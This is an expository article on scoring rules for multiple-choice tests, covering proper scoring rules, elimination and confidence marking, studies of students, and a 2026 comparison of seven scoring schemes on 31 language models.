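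The spherical score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to Roby's work in psychology, is qᵢ/√(Σqⱼ²), and higher is better. If we treat the beliefs and the report as vectors, the expected score is the length of the belief vector times the cosine of the angle between the two. It is highest when both vectors point the same way, and since each set of probabilities sums to 1, the report must then equal the beliefs.

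The table gives the hesitant respondent's expected scores for four possible reports.

| Report for A, B, C, D | Linear (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic penalty in bits (lower is better) | Spherical (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.365 | 0.635 | 1.65 | 0.604 |
| Exaggerated: 0.8, 0.12, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.766 | 1.97 | 0.550 |
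| Certain: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | Infinite | 0.500 |
| Uniform: 0.25 each | 0.250 | 0.750 | 2.00 | 0.500 |

Honesty does best under every rule except the linear one.

### How the proper rules differ

With three or more options, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability given to the correct option. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) credits the proof to Bernardo (1979) and notes that language modelling relies heavily on this score. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the respondent divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

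Suppose A is correct. One respondent has ruled out C and D and gives A and B 0.5 each. Another gives A 0.45 and splits the remaining 0.55 evenly among B, C and D. The logarithmic penalty is smaller for the first respondent, at 1 bit against 1.15. The Brier penalty is larger for the first respondent, at 0.50 against 0.40, because it penalizes the large probability on B.

An examiner who wants to credit elimination may find the Brier result perverse, but one who worries about misinformation may welcome it, since a strong belief in one wrong answer can do more harm than vague doubt. The reversal disappears over many questions if both respondents are well calibrated. The one who rules out distractors would then have the better average Brier score, 0.50 against 0.70.

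The rules also treat extreme answers differently. The Brier and spherical scores are bounded, but the logarithmic score is not, as *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) points out. Under the logarithmic score, a respondent who gives the correct option a probability of zero on one question out of 100 gets an infinite average penalty, however well they did on the other 99.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they weight the thresholds used in negative marking. Under negative marking, a respondent can endorse a claim such as "A is correct" or leave it blank, and the penalty makes endorsing worthwhile only above some probability t. Gneiting and Raftery review a theorem by Schervish which implies that, under mild conditions, any proper rule for yes/no questions is a weighted mixture of such threshold rules. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights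 them by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. This makes it suitable for an examiner who cares about the difference between 99% and 99.9% certainty.

Two probability answers that are equally far from the true frequency can score differently. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Suppose statements of some kind are true 80% of the time, and one respondent always says 70% while another always says 90%. Their Brier scores are equal on average, but the respondent who says 70% does better on the logarithmic score and the one who says 90% does better on the spherical score.

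Every proper scoring rule gives the top rank to a respondent who reports the true probabilities, but different rules can rank the same imperfect respondents differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this can happen even with unlimited data. To rank imperfect respondents, an evaluator therefore has to decide which errors matter most, and should do so before seeing the results.

### Deriving a rule from axioms

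In *A singular choice for multiple choice* (2006), Frandsen and Schwartzbach argue that five "self-evident axioms" completely determine the correct scoring strategy for tests in which respondents may tick several options. On the page for their software, BRICS's *Multiple Choice Tool*, they call this strategy the "first (and only) mathematically correct" one for tests that allow partial knowledge.

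Larsen (2016), in *Multiple Choice Grading*, goes through a version of the derivation. Let R(k, a) be the score for ticking a of the k options when the correct one is among them. The axioms are:

- Ticking nothing scores zero.
- Ticking everything scores zero.
- Ticking only the correct option scores more than zero.
- Ticking options at random scores zero on average.
- Two separate questions earn the same total as one question that combines them.

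Larsen illustrates the last axiom by merging a three-option question about the sum of a series with a yes/no question about whether 42 is prime, which gives one six-option question. Answering it takes the same knowledge as answering the two separately, so R(k₁k₂, a₁a₂) should equal R(k₁, a₁) + R(k₂, a₂).

Among continuous functions, only logarithms turn products into sums, so R must have the form c log k + c′ log a. Ticking every option scores zero, so c′ = −c and R = c log(k/a). The axiom about random ticking then sets the loss for missing the correct option at a/(k − a) times R.

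This formula is closely related to the logarithmic score. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over *a* options, including the correct one, gives the correct option 1/*a*, compared with 1/*k* for a uniform answer. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by log(*k*/*a*), so the credit equals the improvement in logarithmic score over a uniform answer. If the respondent leaves out the correct option, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, but this formula's penalty is finite.

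Danvy and Rasmussen later showed that the axioms allow a family of rules. In their version, the axiom about combined questions applies only when the respondent ticks some but not all of the options. We can then set the score for ticking everything to zero without forcing c′ to equal −c. Any rule with R = log(kᵖ/a^q) qualifies if p is positive and q lies between 0 and p.

The choice of rule within this family can change a respondent's answer. Under Frandsen and Schwartzbach's rule, where p = q = 1, the hesitant respondent does best to tick A alone. With q = 0, they get full marks whenever the correct option is among their ticks. If full marks are 1 point, they expect 0.33 from ticking A, 0.60 from A and B, and 0.80 from A, B and C, so they should leave out only D.

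A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting gives the best score, but none of the axioms requires this. The case for a logarithm also depends on the axiom about combined questions. Danvy and Rasmussen note that a rule Thurstone published in 1919, which is the Coombs rule divided by k − 1, satisfies all the other axioms.

Different starting assumptions lead to different scoring rules. In *An axiomatization of multiple-choice test scoring*, Zapechelnyuk uses axioms to justify the version of subset selection that Otoyo and Bush tested. Under this rule, an answer that selects m options gets 1/m of the maximum score if the correct option is among them.

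### The uniform answer as a baseline

A respondent who gives each of k options a probability of 1/k has a Brier score of 1 − 1/k whichever option is correct, which is 0.75 with four options and 0.9 with ten. The worst possible score is 2, for giving a wrong option a probability of 1, so a respondent who knows nothing can get a respectable-looking score by giving every option the same probability.

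Someone who always claims certainty has an average score of twice their error rate. With four options, they must be right more than 62.5% of the time to beat someone who knows nothing and gives each option 25%. At 60% accuracy they score 0.80, which is worse than the other person's 0.75. This ranking makes sense if people will act on the stated probabilities, but much less sense if they will only use the top answer.

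The baseline also matters when comparing tests with different numbers of options. A score of 0.8 is worse than a uniform answer would get on four-option questions, but better than a uniform answer would get on ten-option questions. Dividing the score by 1 − 1/k and subtracting the result from 1 puts both tests on a common scale, with 0 for a uniform answer and 1 for a perfect one. The hesitant respondent's expected score on this scale is about 0.15.

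Gneiting and Raftery warn that rescaled scores of this general kind, which meteorologists call skill scores, are usually improper. This happens when the reference forecast's score depends on the outcome. A uniform answer gets the same score whatever the outcome, so using it as the reference keeps the rule proper.

Logarithmic scales can also make a high baseline hard to see. Klinger's *Experimental Validation of Learning Accomplishment* describes tests at the University of California, Los Angeles, with three-option questions and a roughly logarithmic scale capped at −100 and +30 points. "Don't know" earned 0 points. When scores are rescaled to run from 0% to 100%, a student who answers "don't know" to every question gets 76.9%. Four of the 12 students in one trial quiz scored lower than that, so they would have done better by answering "don't know" throughout.

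### Scoring only the chosen answer

If an evaluator records a probability only for the option the respondent chooses, the Brier score is (c − r)², where c is the stated confidence and r is 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. This version ranges from 0 to 1, while the version covering all options ranges from 0 to 2, so a reported Brier score is ambiguous unless the report specifies which version it uses.

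The chosen-answer score and the full Brier score can rank respondents in opposite orders. Respondent P from the earlier calibration example got 70 of 100 answers right and always stated 0.70, for a chosen-answer score of 0.21. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and always states 0.25 gets a better (lower) score of 0.1875. The full Brier score corrects this ranking, giving P 0.48 and the blind guesser 0.75 if P spreads the remaining 0.30 evenly over the other options.

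Respondents can even improve their expected chosen-answer score by choosing an answer they think is less likely to be correct. Reporting confidence honestly in both cases, the hesitant respondent expects a penalty of 0.25 for choosing A with a confidence of 0.5, but only 0.0475 for choosing D with a confidence of 0.05. An evaluator who uses this score should therefore report accuracy beside it and should not let respondents optimize it alone.

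### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

We can split the Brier score into three parts to see where it comes from. To do so, we group answers by stated confidence and compare the share right in each group with the confidence stated and with the share right overall:

Brier score = calibration penalty − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of correct answers and the overall share, so it is high when confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. Uncertainty is s(1 − s), where s is the overall share of correct answers.

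Respondent Q also got 70 of 100 answers right. Q gave a probability of 0.95 for 60 answers, and 90% of those were right. Q gave 0.80 for the other 40, and 40% of those were right. The calibration penalty is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.40² = 0.0655, and the resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06.

| Respondent | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Uncertainty | Chosen-answer Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
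| P | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Q | 0.0655 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.2155 |

P has a slightly better score, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to trust. Correcting the calibration of Q, as in the earlier example, would remove the penalty and lower Q's score to 0.15.

The same split works for full distributions, using squared distances between whole sets of probabilities. If a test has four options and each position is correct equally often, uncertainty is 0.75. A respondent who always assigns 0.25 to every option has no calibration penalty and no resolution, so their score is 0.75. A respondent does better than this only if their resolution exceeds their calibration penalty.

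The three parts of the split add up exactly only when every answer in a group has the same stated probabilities. Full distributions rarely repeat, so analysts usually have to group similar ones, which makes the split approximate.

### When honesty stops paying

Under a proper rule, honest reporting is the best strategy only for respondents who want points, are risk-neutral and understand the rule. A pass mark can make gambling sensible here too. Suppose passing a one-question test requires a Brier score below 0.3. The hesitant respondent is sure to fail if they report honestly, because their best possible score is 0.365, but they pass half the time if they claim certainty in A. A prize for the top score can also tempt people to exaggerate their confidence.

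Risk aversion pushes people to report less confidence than they have. Suppose a respondent is 80% sure that the answer to a true/false question is "true". If a penalty twice as large feels four times as bad to them, their best report is about 61%, which the examiner could mistake for real doubt.

Someone who misunderstands the rule may also give misleading numbers. If the hesitant respondent thinks the examiner is using the linear rule, they will claim to be certain of A, and their expected Brier score will rise from 0.635 to 1.0. Even someone who understands the rule has little reason to be precise, because moving 0.1 of probability from one option to another in an honest answer adds only 0.02 to the expected score.

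Proper rules are useful even when the respondent doesn't care about points, as may be true of a language model. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends strictly proper rules even when no human forecaster is involved, such as when choosing a model's parameters. On average, these rules give the best score to the probabilities that match how often each outcome occurs. An evaluator can therefore use them to measure how well a model's stated probabilities fit the correct answers, but needs other evidence that the model was reporting its own beliefs.

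## What examinations of people found

The calculations so far show how a respondent with known beliefs should answer. Researchers have also given questions in these formats to students, university applicants and survey respondents to find out how people actually answer and whether the extra detail gives a better measure of what they know.

Researchers often judge a test by its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between examinees and not from luck. A reliability of 1 means that luck plays no part. If a test has reliability r, a test n times as long with similar questions has a reliability of

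nr/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With the Spearman–Brown formula, researchers can express the benefit of a better format as a number of extra questions. A reliable test isn't always valid, meaning that it doesn't always measure what the examiner wants to know. If a scoring rule favours bold students, and the same students are bold every time, the rule can raise reliability while making the test less valid.

### Students with a known amount of knowledge

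Examiners can't normally see what an examinee believes, so it is hard to tell whether a new format measures it. Poizner and colleagues therefore supplied the knowledge themselves. They wrote questions on obscure subjects, such as Kentucky rifles and the life of Charles Sherrington, and gave 507 psychology students fact sheets with enough information to rule out one, two, three or four of the five options. One question asked for the three features that identify a Kentucky rifle. A student whose sheet mentioned only the flint ignition could eliminate one option, while one whose sheet listed all three features knew the answer.

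A third of the students chose one option per question. Another third ranked the options from 5 (best) to 1 (worst), and their score was the number they gave the correct option. The rest gave each option a probability and received a logarithmic score. Only 8 of the 16 questions counted. The fact sheets for the other 8 gave more or less help than usual, so that students wouldn't notice they could eliminate the same number of options on every question that counted.

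Because the experimenters knew what each student knew, they could calculate how reliable each format would be if everyone used it perfectly. For example, two students might each have ruled out three options, leaving the same two. If they must choose one, they guess, and one may score 1 and the other 0 despite having the same knowledge. If they rank the options, the correct one comes first or second, so each scores 5 or 4. If they give probabilities, both write 0.5 for each remaining option and always get the same score.

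Poizner and colleagues found that a single-choice test would need 1.52 times as many questions to be as reliable as one that asks for rankings, and 1.63 times as many to be as reliable as one that asks for probabilities. Ranking had a reliability of 0.66, so these ratios imply about 0.56 for single choices and 0.68 for probabilities.

| Response mode | Reliability with perfect use | Reliability obtained |
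|---|---|---|
| Choose one option | 0.56 | About 0.56 |
| Rank all five | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Give probabilities | 1.00 | About 0.68 |

Ranking the options and giving them probabilities both worked better than choosing a single answer. Probabilities did barely better than ranking, although in theory the gap should have been far larger. The students had the necessary information, but many evidently didn't turn it into the ideal probabilities. The figure for probabilities also leaves out two of the 169 students, who had clearly misunderstood the system or refused to cooperate. Including them lowered it substantially, and an examiner marking a real test couldn't drop them. The instructions were not obviously to blame, since 32 other students had averaged 7.59 out of 8 on a quiz about them. Poizner and colleagues expected practice to help, because these students were using the system for the first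 time.

The experiment was set up to favour the richer formats. In each group, 106 of the 169 students could eliminate exactly three options, a mix chosen because theory predicted that the formats would then differ clearly in reliability. The fact sheets were also designed to leave students indifferent between the remaining options and never to lead them to eliminate the correct one, whereas real examinees have hunches and false beliefs.

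A follow-up used ordinary vocabulary questions and 63 more advanced psychology students, each of whom answered eight questions in each of the three formats. Probabilities again had the highest average reliability and single choices the lowest. On harder sets of questions, though, the reliability of probabilities fell while that of the other two formats rose. Each of these estimates comes from only 20 to 23 students, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

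### Seven methods in four subjects

In *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests*, Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo compared seven testing methods on six criteria, using questions from four content areas. The examinees were applicants to Israeli universities, and different people used each method.

A surprisingly large share of the applicants used the special features of the new methods. More able examinees were on average better judges of how much they knew, so they could gain more from a format that rewards such judgement. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because when people report how sure they are, a single total combines their knowledge of the subject with their ability to judge that knowledge.

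No method produced the best results in every subject. According to the summary of the Israeli scores in *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* (Bond, Bodger and colleagues, 2013), elimination produced higher marks than negative marking in general knowledge and mathematical reasoning, equal marks in figural reasoning and lower marks in general reasoning. The two methods' marks were about the same when averaged over the four subjects. Karlsson and Lunander found that the scoring rule for the confidence method in this comparison rewarded exaggeration, so a poor result for that method would be weak evidence about confidence answers under a better rule.

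The wider evidence on reliability is just as mixed. Vanderoost and colleagues list two studies in which elimination was more reliable than negative marking, one of them the Israeli comparison. They also list two studies, by Hakstian and Kansup and by Jaradat and Tollefson, that found little or no improvement over traditional scoring.

### Elimination in ordinary courses

People may need longer than an experiment of an hour or two to get used to a new format. Bradbard and Green (1986), in *Use of the Coombs Elimination Procedure in Classroom Tests*, followed 29 statistics students through five tests. They told the students to mark the wrong options and explained the Coombs scoring, then estimated what each would have scored on a standard test.

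Students guessed less under the Coombs procedure, and less still as the course went on. Reliability was modestly higher than the estimate for a standard test. But it didn't rise further between the first and last exams, even though guessing fell, which casts some doubt on the idea that less guessing explains the improvement. The study had only 29 students and a simulated comparison, so it can't settle the question.

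Bond and colleagues gave 176 life-science students at Swansea University a voluntary practice test of 25 five-option questions. The students answered the same questions on two sheets, one for a single choice with negative marking and one for elimination under a Coombs-type rule. First-year students averaged 44.0% on single choices and 48.3% on elimination. Second-year students averaged 34.6% and 38.0%.

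The Coombs rule gives more marks than standard negative marking for the same partial knowledge, so these gains don't show that students knew more or that the elimination scores were more accurate. Filling in both sheets for each question may also have affected how students answered. Little was at stake for the participants, who were offered chocolates and textbooks, and many admitted that they hadn't revised properly.

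Bond and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's scores in either format. On average, first-year students agreed that elimination made them feel more relaxed and disagreed that choosing a single answer did.

### Elimination against negative marking in Leuven

Vanderoost and colleagues tested elimination with 683 medical students at KU Leuven in Belgium, in final exams where the marks counted. The exams covered paediatrics (40 questions) and gynaecology (80 questions), and every question had five options. A curriculum reform had put two year groups in the same courses. In paediatrics, the first-year master's students used elimination with the Arnold and Arnold rule, and the second-year students had negative marking. The groups swapped formats for gynaecology, so every student used both formats, but on different questions.

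The design can't separate the effect of the scoring method from that of the year group within a single course, so Vanderoost and colleagues looked for effects that appeared in both courses. Some of the main figures are below, with ranges covering the two dates of each exam.

| Measure | Negative marking | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Students leaving at least one paediatrics question blank | 71–82% | 32–50% |
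| Students leaving at least one gynaecology question blank | 92–93% | 66–77% |
| Average gynaecology blanks, women, first date | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Average gynaecology blanks, men, first date | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Agreement with "My stress levels were high" (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.10 |

Depending on the exam and date, between 95.5% and 98.4% of students used the chance to show partial knowledge by keeping two, three or four options on at least one question. On average they did so on 15% to 19% of questions, and they most often kept two options. This is surprising because the Arnold and Arnold rule gives a risk-neutral student no reason to keep more than one. The students may have been avoiding risk, following the instructions literally, or undecided.

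The finding on guessing is ambiguous in the same way. The share of answers that settled on a single option was 11.2 percentage points lower under elimination. Vanderoost and colleagues interpret this as indirect evidence of less guessing, but acknowledge that cautious students may have hedged even when they were fairly sure. Only paired answers from the same student to the same question could show which explanation is right.

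Women left more gynaecology questions blank than men under negative marking, and elimination largely removed this difference. There was no such difference in paediatrics under negative marking.

Vanderoost and colleagues adjusted the marks for grade average, gender and exam date, found no significant effect of scoring method, and concluded that average scores were similar. But their model allows the effect of scoring method to vary with grade average, and the coefficient they test is the effect at a grade average of zero, which no student had. For a man with a grade average of 70% who took gynaecology on the first date, the published coefficients imply a mark about 0.9 points higher under negative marking than under elimination, on exams where group averages ran from about 12 to 15. Two of the paper's tables also list the raw gynaecology averages under opposite groups. The results do support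 the narrower claim that this version of elimination doesn't inflate grades. Under its scoring rule, students who hedge while leaning towards one option can expect slightly lower marks.

The findings on anxiety and preference are weaker. Only 27% of students returned the questionnaire, which wasn't a validated measure of anxiety. Respondents reported more stress under negative marking when they rated each format separately, but were neutral when asked directly whether negative marking was more stressful. Their average preference rating for elimination was 3.16 on a five-point scale, which was not significantly above neutral, although the paper's abstract says students preferred elimination.

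Some students and teachers objected to partial credit in medicine because a student could earn points without ruling out a dangerous treatment. The Arnold and Arnold rule limits this by giving less than half marks for any partial knowledge, so a student cannot pass with partial knowledge alone.

### From crossed-out options to an ability estimate

An elimination answer can rule out all or only some of the wrong options, so a statistical model that records only right or wrong discards some of the information in the answer. Wu, De Laet and Janssen (2019) derived a partial credit model for elimination answers in *Modeling partial knowledge on multiple-choice items using elimination testing*. Such a model estimates a person's ability from ordered score levels.

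The simplest starting point is the Rasch model for right/wrong questions. It places a person's ability θ and a question's difficulty b on the same scale and gives the probability of success as

e^(θ − b)/(1 + e^(θ − b)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. To apply this to elimination, we can treat each distractor as a small question of its own, in which success means crossing it out. Assume for now that the student never crosses out the correct option and that the decisions are independent of one another. With three distractors of difficulty b₁, b₂ and b₃, the probability of crossing out the first two and keeping the third is proportional to

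e^(θ − b₁) × e^(θ − b₂) = e^(2θ) × e^(−b₁ − b₂).

There are three ways to cross out exactly two distractors, and all of them contain the same factor e^(2θ). Adding them up gives e^(2θ) times a number that depends only on the difficulties, which we can call γ₂. The other levels work the same way, so the probability of crossing out s distractors is

P(s) = γₛe^(sθ)/(γ₀ + γ₁e^θ + γ₂e^(2θ) + γ₃e^(3θ)).

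This is a partial credit model. *Modeling sums of binary responses by the partial credit model* (1997) shows that sums of independent Rasch responses always follow this form. The odds of reaching level s rather than the level below are e^(θ − δₛ), where δₛ = ln(γₛ₋₁/γₛ), so these odds rise with ability, θ, at every level.

The table gives the probabilities for an invented question whose distractors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. The last column shows the chance of a right answer if the same person had to choose one option and guessed among those they couldn't eliminate. Bechger, Maris and colleagues (2003), in *The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items*, study a model of ordinary multiple-choice answers that assumes people guess this way.

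| Ability | None crossed out | One | Two | All three | Right if choosing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Elimination separates these three people much better than a single choice does. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information. For the elimination score, it is the variance of the number of options crossed out, which is 0.64 at ability 0. For the single choice, it is the squared slope of the success probability divided by p(1 − p), which is 0.08. In this example, one elimination answer would therefore give nearly eight times as much information as a single choice. Wu, De Laet and Janssen also report more accurate ability estimates from their model, which they illustrate with an engineering exam.

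*IRT models for subjective weights of options of multiple choice questions* (2000) predicts a smaller gain from richer answers, in which students spread tokens over the options, or draw a line beside each one, to show how correct it seems. With modest parameter values, these answers give more than twice the information of right/wrong scoring, so a test could reach the same accuracy with fewer than half as many questions. Both predicted gains are larger than the factor of 1.5 to 1.6 that Poizner and colleagues measured with real students. The predictions depend on people reporting what they know as the model describes, and the Oklahoma students fell well short of that.

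Independence is the least realistic assumption in the derivation above. Exactly one option is correct, so a student who becomes surer that B is wrong should also reconsider how likely C is. Verhelst and Verstralen, in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, show that the partial credit model can also describe sums of responses that depend on one another. They warn against reading δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ as the difficulties of successive steps in solving a question. A student who crossed out two options did not necessarily pass an easy stage and then a harder one.

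Counting crossed-out options also loses some detail. From the counts alone, an analyst can estimate the difficulties of the three distractors, but can't tell which difficulty belongs to which distractor. The scale should also distinguish a firm false belief from ignorance, but the scoring in *MCQ – Oust the Incorrect* gives zero both to someone who crosses out the correct option and to someone who crosses out nothing.

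### Risk, wording and misunderstanding

Simulation can isolate the effect of risk aversion on people's answers. In *Elimination scoring versus correction for guessing*, Wu, De Laet and Janssen used a Rasch model to estimate how likely an examinee of a given ability would be to judge each option correct. They then used prospect theory to predict which answer that examinee would give at different levels of risk aversion.

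In the simulation, ability affected expected scores far more than risk aversion did. Risk aversion strongly affected which answers examinees gave, especially at lower abilities, and examinees of medium ability benefited from elimination. The simulated examinees all understood the rules, had beliefs that matched the Rasch probabilities, and chose as prospect theory predicts. The results therefore show how much risk aversion could matter, but not how cautious real students are or how often they misjudge what they know.

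Wu and colleagues studied certainty-based marking with 334 physiotherapy students and six exams, and estimated the students' risk attitudes from their real answers. They attribute the students' under- and overstatement of certainty to these attitudes. However, they estimated each chance of success with a statistical model and didn't know what the student believed. A student who wrongly thought they knew the answer would also seem to overstate their certainty, without deliberately taking a risk.

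Wording affects which options people keep, even without a penalty. In the two experiments of *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment* (1997), people kept significantly more options when they crossed out bad ones than when they marked good ones, though both procedures should leave the same set. The sets left by elimination also contained the right answer more often. People don't cross out an option that seems neither clearly good nor clearly bad, but they don't mark it as good either, so the two procedures measure partial knowledge with different cutoffs.

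*Decision making under internal uncertainty* describes a similar effect of how points are presented. Participants took a 40-question general-knowledge test, including 6 questions that nobody could solve, under a rule that either only added points or only deducted them. Their willingness to answer depended on the rule, even though answering every question was the best strategy under both.

Training can help students understand the instructions, but it does not always do so. Students in Leuven had a lecture, an online practice module and a printed summary in the exam, and 95% of those who returned the questionnaire found the elimination instructions clear. Jaradat and Tollefson's students still found their instructions confusing after practice.

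### What lies behind "don't know"

All of these methods assume that people who can't answer a question often know something about the answer. A survey experiment on political knowledge casts doubt on this. Mondak and colleagues had argued that offering a "don't know" option makes surveys underestimate what people know, because some people are less willing to guess than others. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007) asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess, and the guesses were statistically no better than chance.

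This is a direct test, and a good reason not to treat every blank as hidden knowledge. It applies less to exams that penalize wrong answers, where a student may leave a blank to protect their mark, because the survey respondents had no points to lose. A single best guess is also a poor way to detect weak knowledge, since someone who can rule out one of four options will be right only a third of the time, compared with a quarter for someone guessing among all four.

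When the format let them express doubt, the Leuven students did so on many questions they would otherwise have left blank. This shows that they were willing to say more, but not that they were right. To establish partial knowledge, an examiner has to check whether the options people cross out are wrong more often than they would be by chance.

### Why examiners kept number-right scoring

An examiner has to weigh any gain in reliability against the extra time the answers take. In Poizner and colleagues' main experiment, a ranking test was as reliable as a single-choice test with 1.52 times as many questions. If ranking five options takes more than 1.52 times as long as choosing one, a longer single-choice test could match that reliability in the same time and would be much easier to explain. Poizner and colleagues thought the extra time was slight. Leuven students agreed strongly that elimination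 took longer (4.40 out of 5), partly because they had to colour a circle for every option even when they knew the answer. Vanderoost and colleagues note that shortening the exam to make up for the extra time would reduce its reliability.

In 1978, scoring probability answers by hand was also "almost prohibitively time-consuming". Poizner and colleagues recommended ranking for occasional tests, since students learn it quickly, and thought probabilities better suited to computerized courses, where many tests would justify the time spent on training. Computers have since removed most of the scoring work. *Measures of partial knowledge and unexpected responses in multiple-choice tests* describes a system that runs elimination tests and analyses the results automatically. Adoption nevertheless remained low. Slepkov and Godfrey call classroom use of answer-until-correct tests "extremely limited",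 even though students like the format and scratch cards make it easy to run.

Examiners also have to defend their marks to students and sometimes to courts. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* reviews 21 scoring methods and recommends only one, which gives a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Seventeen of the methods deduct points, which the law in some countries, such as Germany, may not allow. The review also recommends scoring rules that are easy to calculate and transparent to examinees. In *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, a survey of Germany's dental schools, every school that responded scored single-answer questions as right or wrong, and none used negative points.

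When exams give partial credit, marks depend heavily on the scoring formula. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* applied many formulas to the same 1,931 answers to questions with several correct options, and the average score per question ranged from 0.5 to 0.98. A school that changed its formula would have to reset its pass mark, and students near that mark could reasonably ask why one formula was fairer than another.

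Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004) also defend number-right scoring on principle. In *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, they argue that penalties for wrong answers don't solve the guessing problem and create new ones. Under number-right scoring, everyone should answer every question, so a student's willingness to take risks matters much less. This is a strong argument against penalties, but it doesn't show that a single choice captures everything worth measuring.

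Some researchers now try to measure partial knowledge without changing the exam. Fukushima, Uchida and Okada (2025), in *Modeling Partial Knowledge in Multiple-Choice Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, work on models that use the particular options a student chooses to infer which skills the student has mastered. Students need no new instructions, but the examiner has to rely on the model's assumptions about why people pick each wrong answer.

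### What could carry over to language models

Several of these obstacles come from the task itself, so a language model could face them too. A model might misread the elimination instructions, or keep more options when asked to cross out bad ones than when asked to mark good ones. It might have enough information to rule out three options and still assign poor probabilities to the other two, as many of the Oklahoma students apparently did. An evaluator could check for this by repeating the Oklahoma experiment with a model, putting facts about an invented subject in the prompt so that the model can eliminate a known number of options.

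Given the Israeli finding about self-knowledge, a richer answer format may put one model ahead of another that knows just as much about the subject, if the first is better at judging what it knows. Evaluators would need to report accuracy separately to distinguish subject knowledge from self-knowledge.

Other obstacles depend on human motives and circumstances. A model doesn't risk losing a degree, colour in circles on an answer sheet, or take an examiner to court. Because models learn from human writing, one might imitate a cautious student when a prompt mentions penalties, but this would be a response to the wording and need not reflect any fear of losing marks.

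Richer answer formats also have different benefits for models. Schools wanted more reliable scores from exams of 40 or 80 questions, since students get tired and exam time is limited. An evaluator can give a model thousands of questions and measure its accuracy precisely from single choices, so saving questions is a much weaker reason to use a richer format. The stronger reason is to learn which answers a model can rule out on a particular question, which more single choices on other questions won't show.

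## Seven scoring schemes tried on 31 language models

In a 2025 position paper, Balepur and colleagues propose that evaluators borrow these scoring rules from education to test language models. They also argue more broadly that multiple-choice tests fit poorly with what people ask chatbots to do. They estimate that only 7.2% of requests in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to judge or compare answers. But multiple-choice questions make up 32% of the tasks in HELM and 79% of those in the Open LLM Leaderboard, two well-known collections of tests. They would prefer more tests in which models write their own answers or justify the option they pick.

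Balepur and colleagues list several faults to repair in the multiple-choice tests that remain. Some questions have leaked into training data, some have no correct answer, and some contain clues that let a model find the right option without seeing the question. To discourage guessing from such clues, they suggest scoring rules based on probability answers, negative marking and elimination. They expect these rules also to reward models that can identify gaps in their knowledge. They admit that such rules may make students anxious, but don't see this as a reason to avoid using them on language models.

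The rules should work better against blind guesses than against clues. A model that recognizes the right option from its wording can be confident and correct, so it will score well under any of the rules. *Check The Scoreboard* (August 2026) tested on 31 models whether the rules bring the other benefits.

### The experiment

The researchers drew 1,000 questions at random from each of three tests. ARC contains school science questions, and MMLU has four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. The third test, introduced in *SuperGPQA* (2025), covers 285 graduate-level fields and averages 9.67 options per question. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Meta and several Chinese developers. The newest, such as GPT-5.2, date from December 2025.

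Each prompt contained the question, a description of the scoring, and an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured text format that software can read.

| Scheme | What the model returns | Scoring stated in the prompt (N options) |
|---|---|---|
| Number-right | One letter | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Negative marking | One letter, or "abstain" | 1 if right, −1/(N − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining |
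| Elimination | A list of options to cross out | 1 per distractor, but 0 in total if the list includes the correct option |
| Elimination with a penalty | The same | 1 per distractor, −N for the correct option |
| Confidence marking | One letter and a level from 1 to 3 | +1 or 0, +2 or −2, +3 or −6 |
| Probability allocation | A weight for every option | No formula |
| Answer until correct | One letter at a time, with feedback | Fewer points with each attempt |

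That makes six alternatives to number-right scoring, or five if the two versions of elimination count as one. The paper's appendix refers to eight schemes because it also counts a reworded number-right prompt used as a control.

The control is a good idea because rewording a prompt can change the ranking of language models even when its meaning stays the same. We can say a new scheme measures something else only if it changes the ranking more than rewording does.

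### How far the rankings moved

*Check The Scoreboard* compares rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With n models, and d standing for the difference between a model's two ranks, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), apart from a small adjustment for ties. These are the correlations with number-right scoring on ARC:

| Change | Correlation with number-right |
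|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters for the options | 0.98 |
| Options shuffled | 0.96 |
| Confidence marking | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 |
| Instructions reworded | 0.93 |
| Probability allocation | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination, with or without a penalty | 0.80 |

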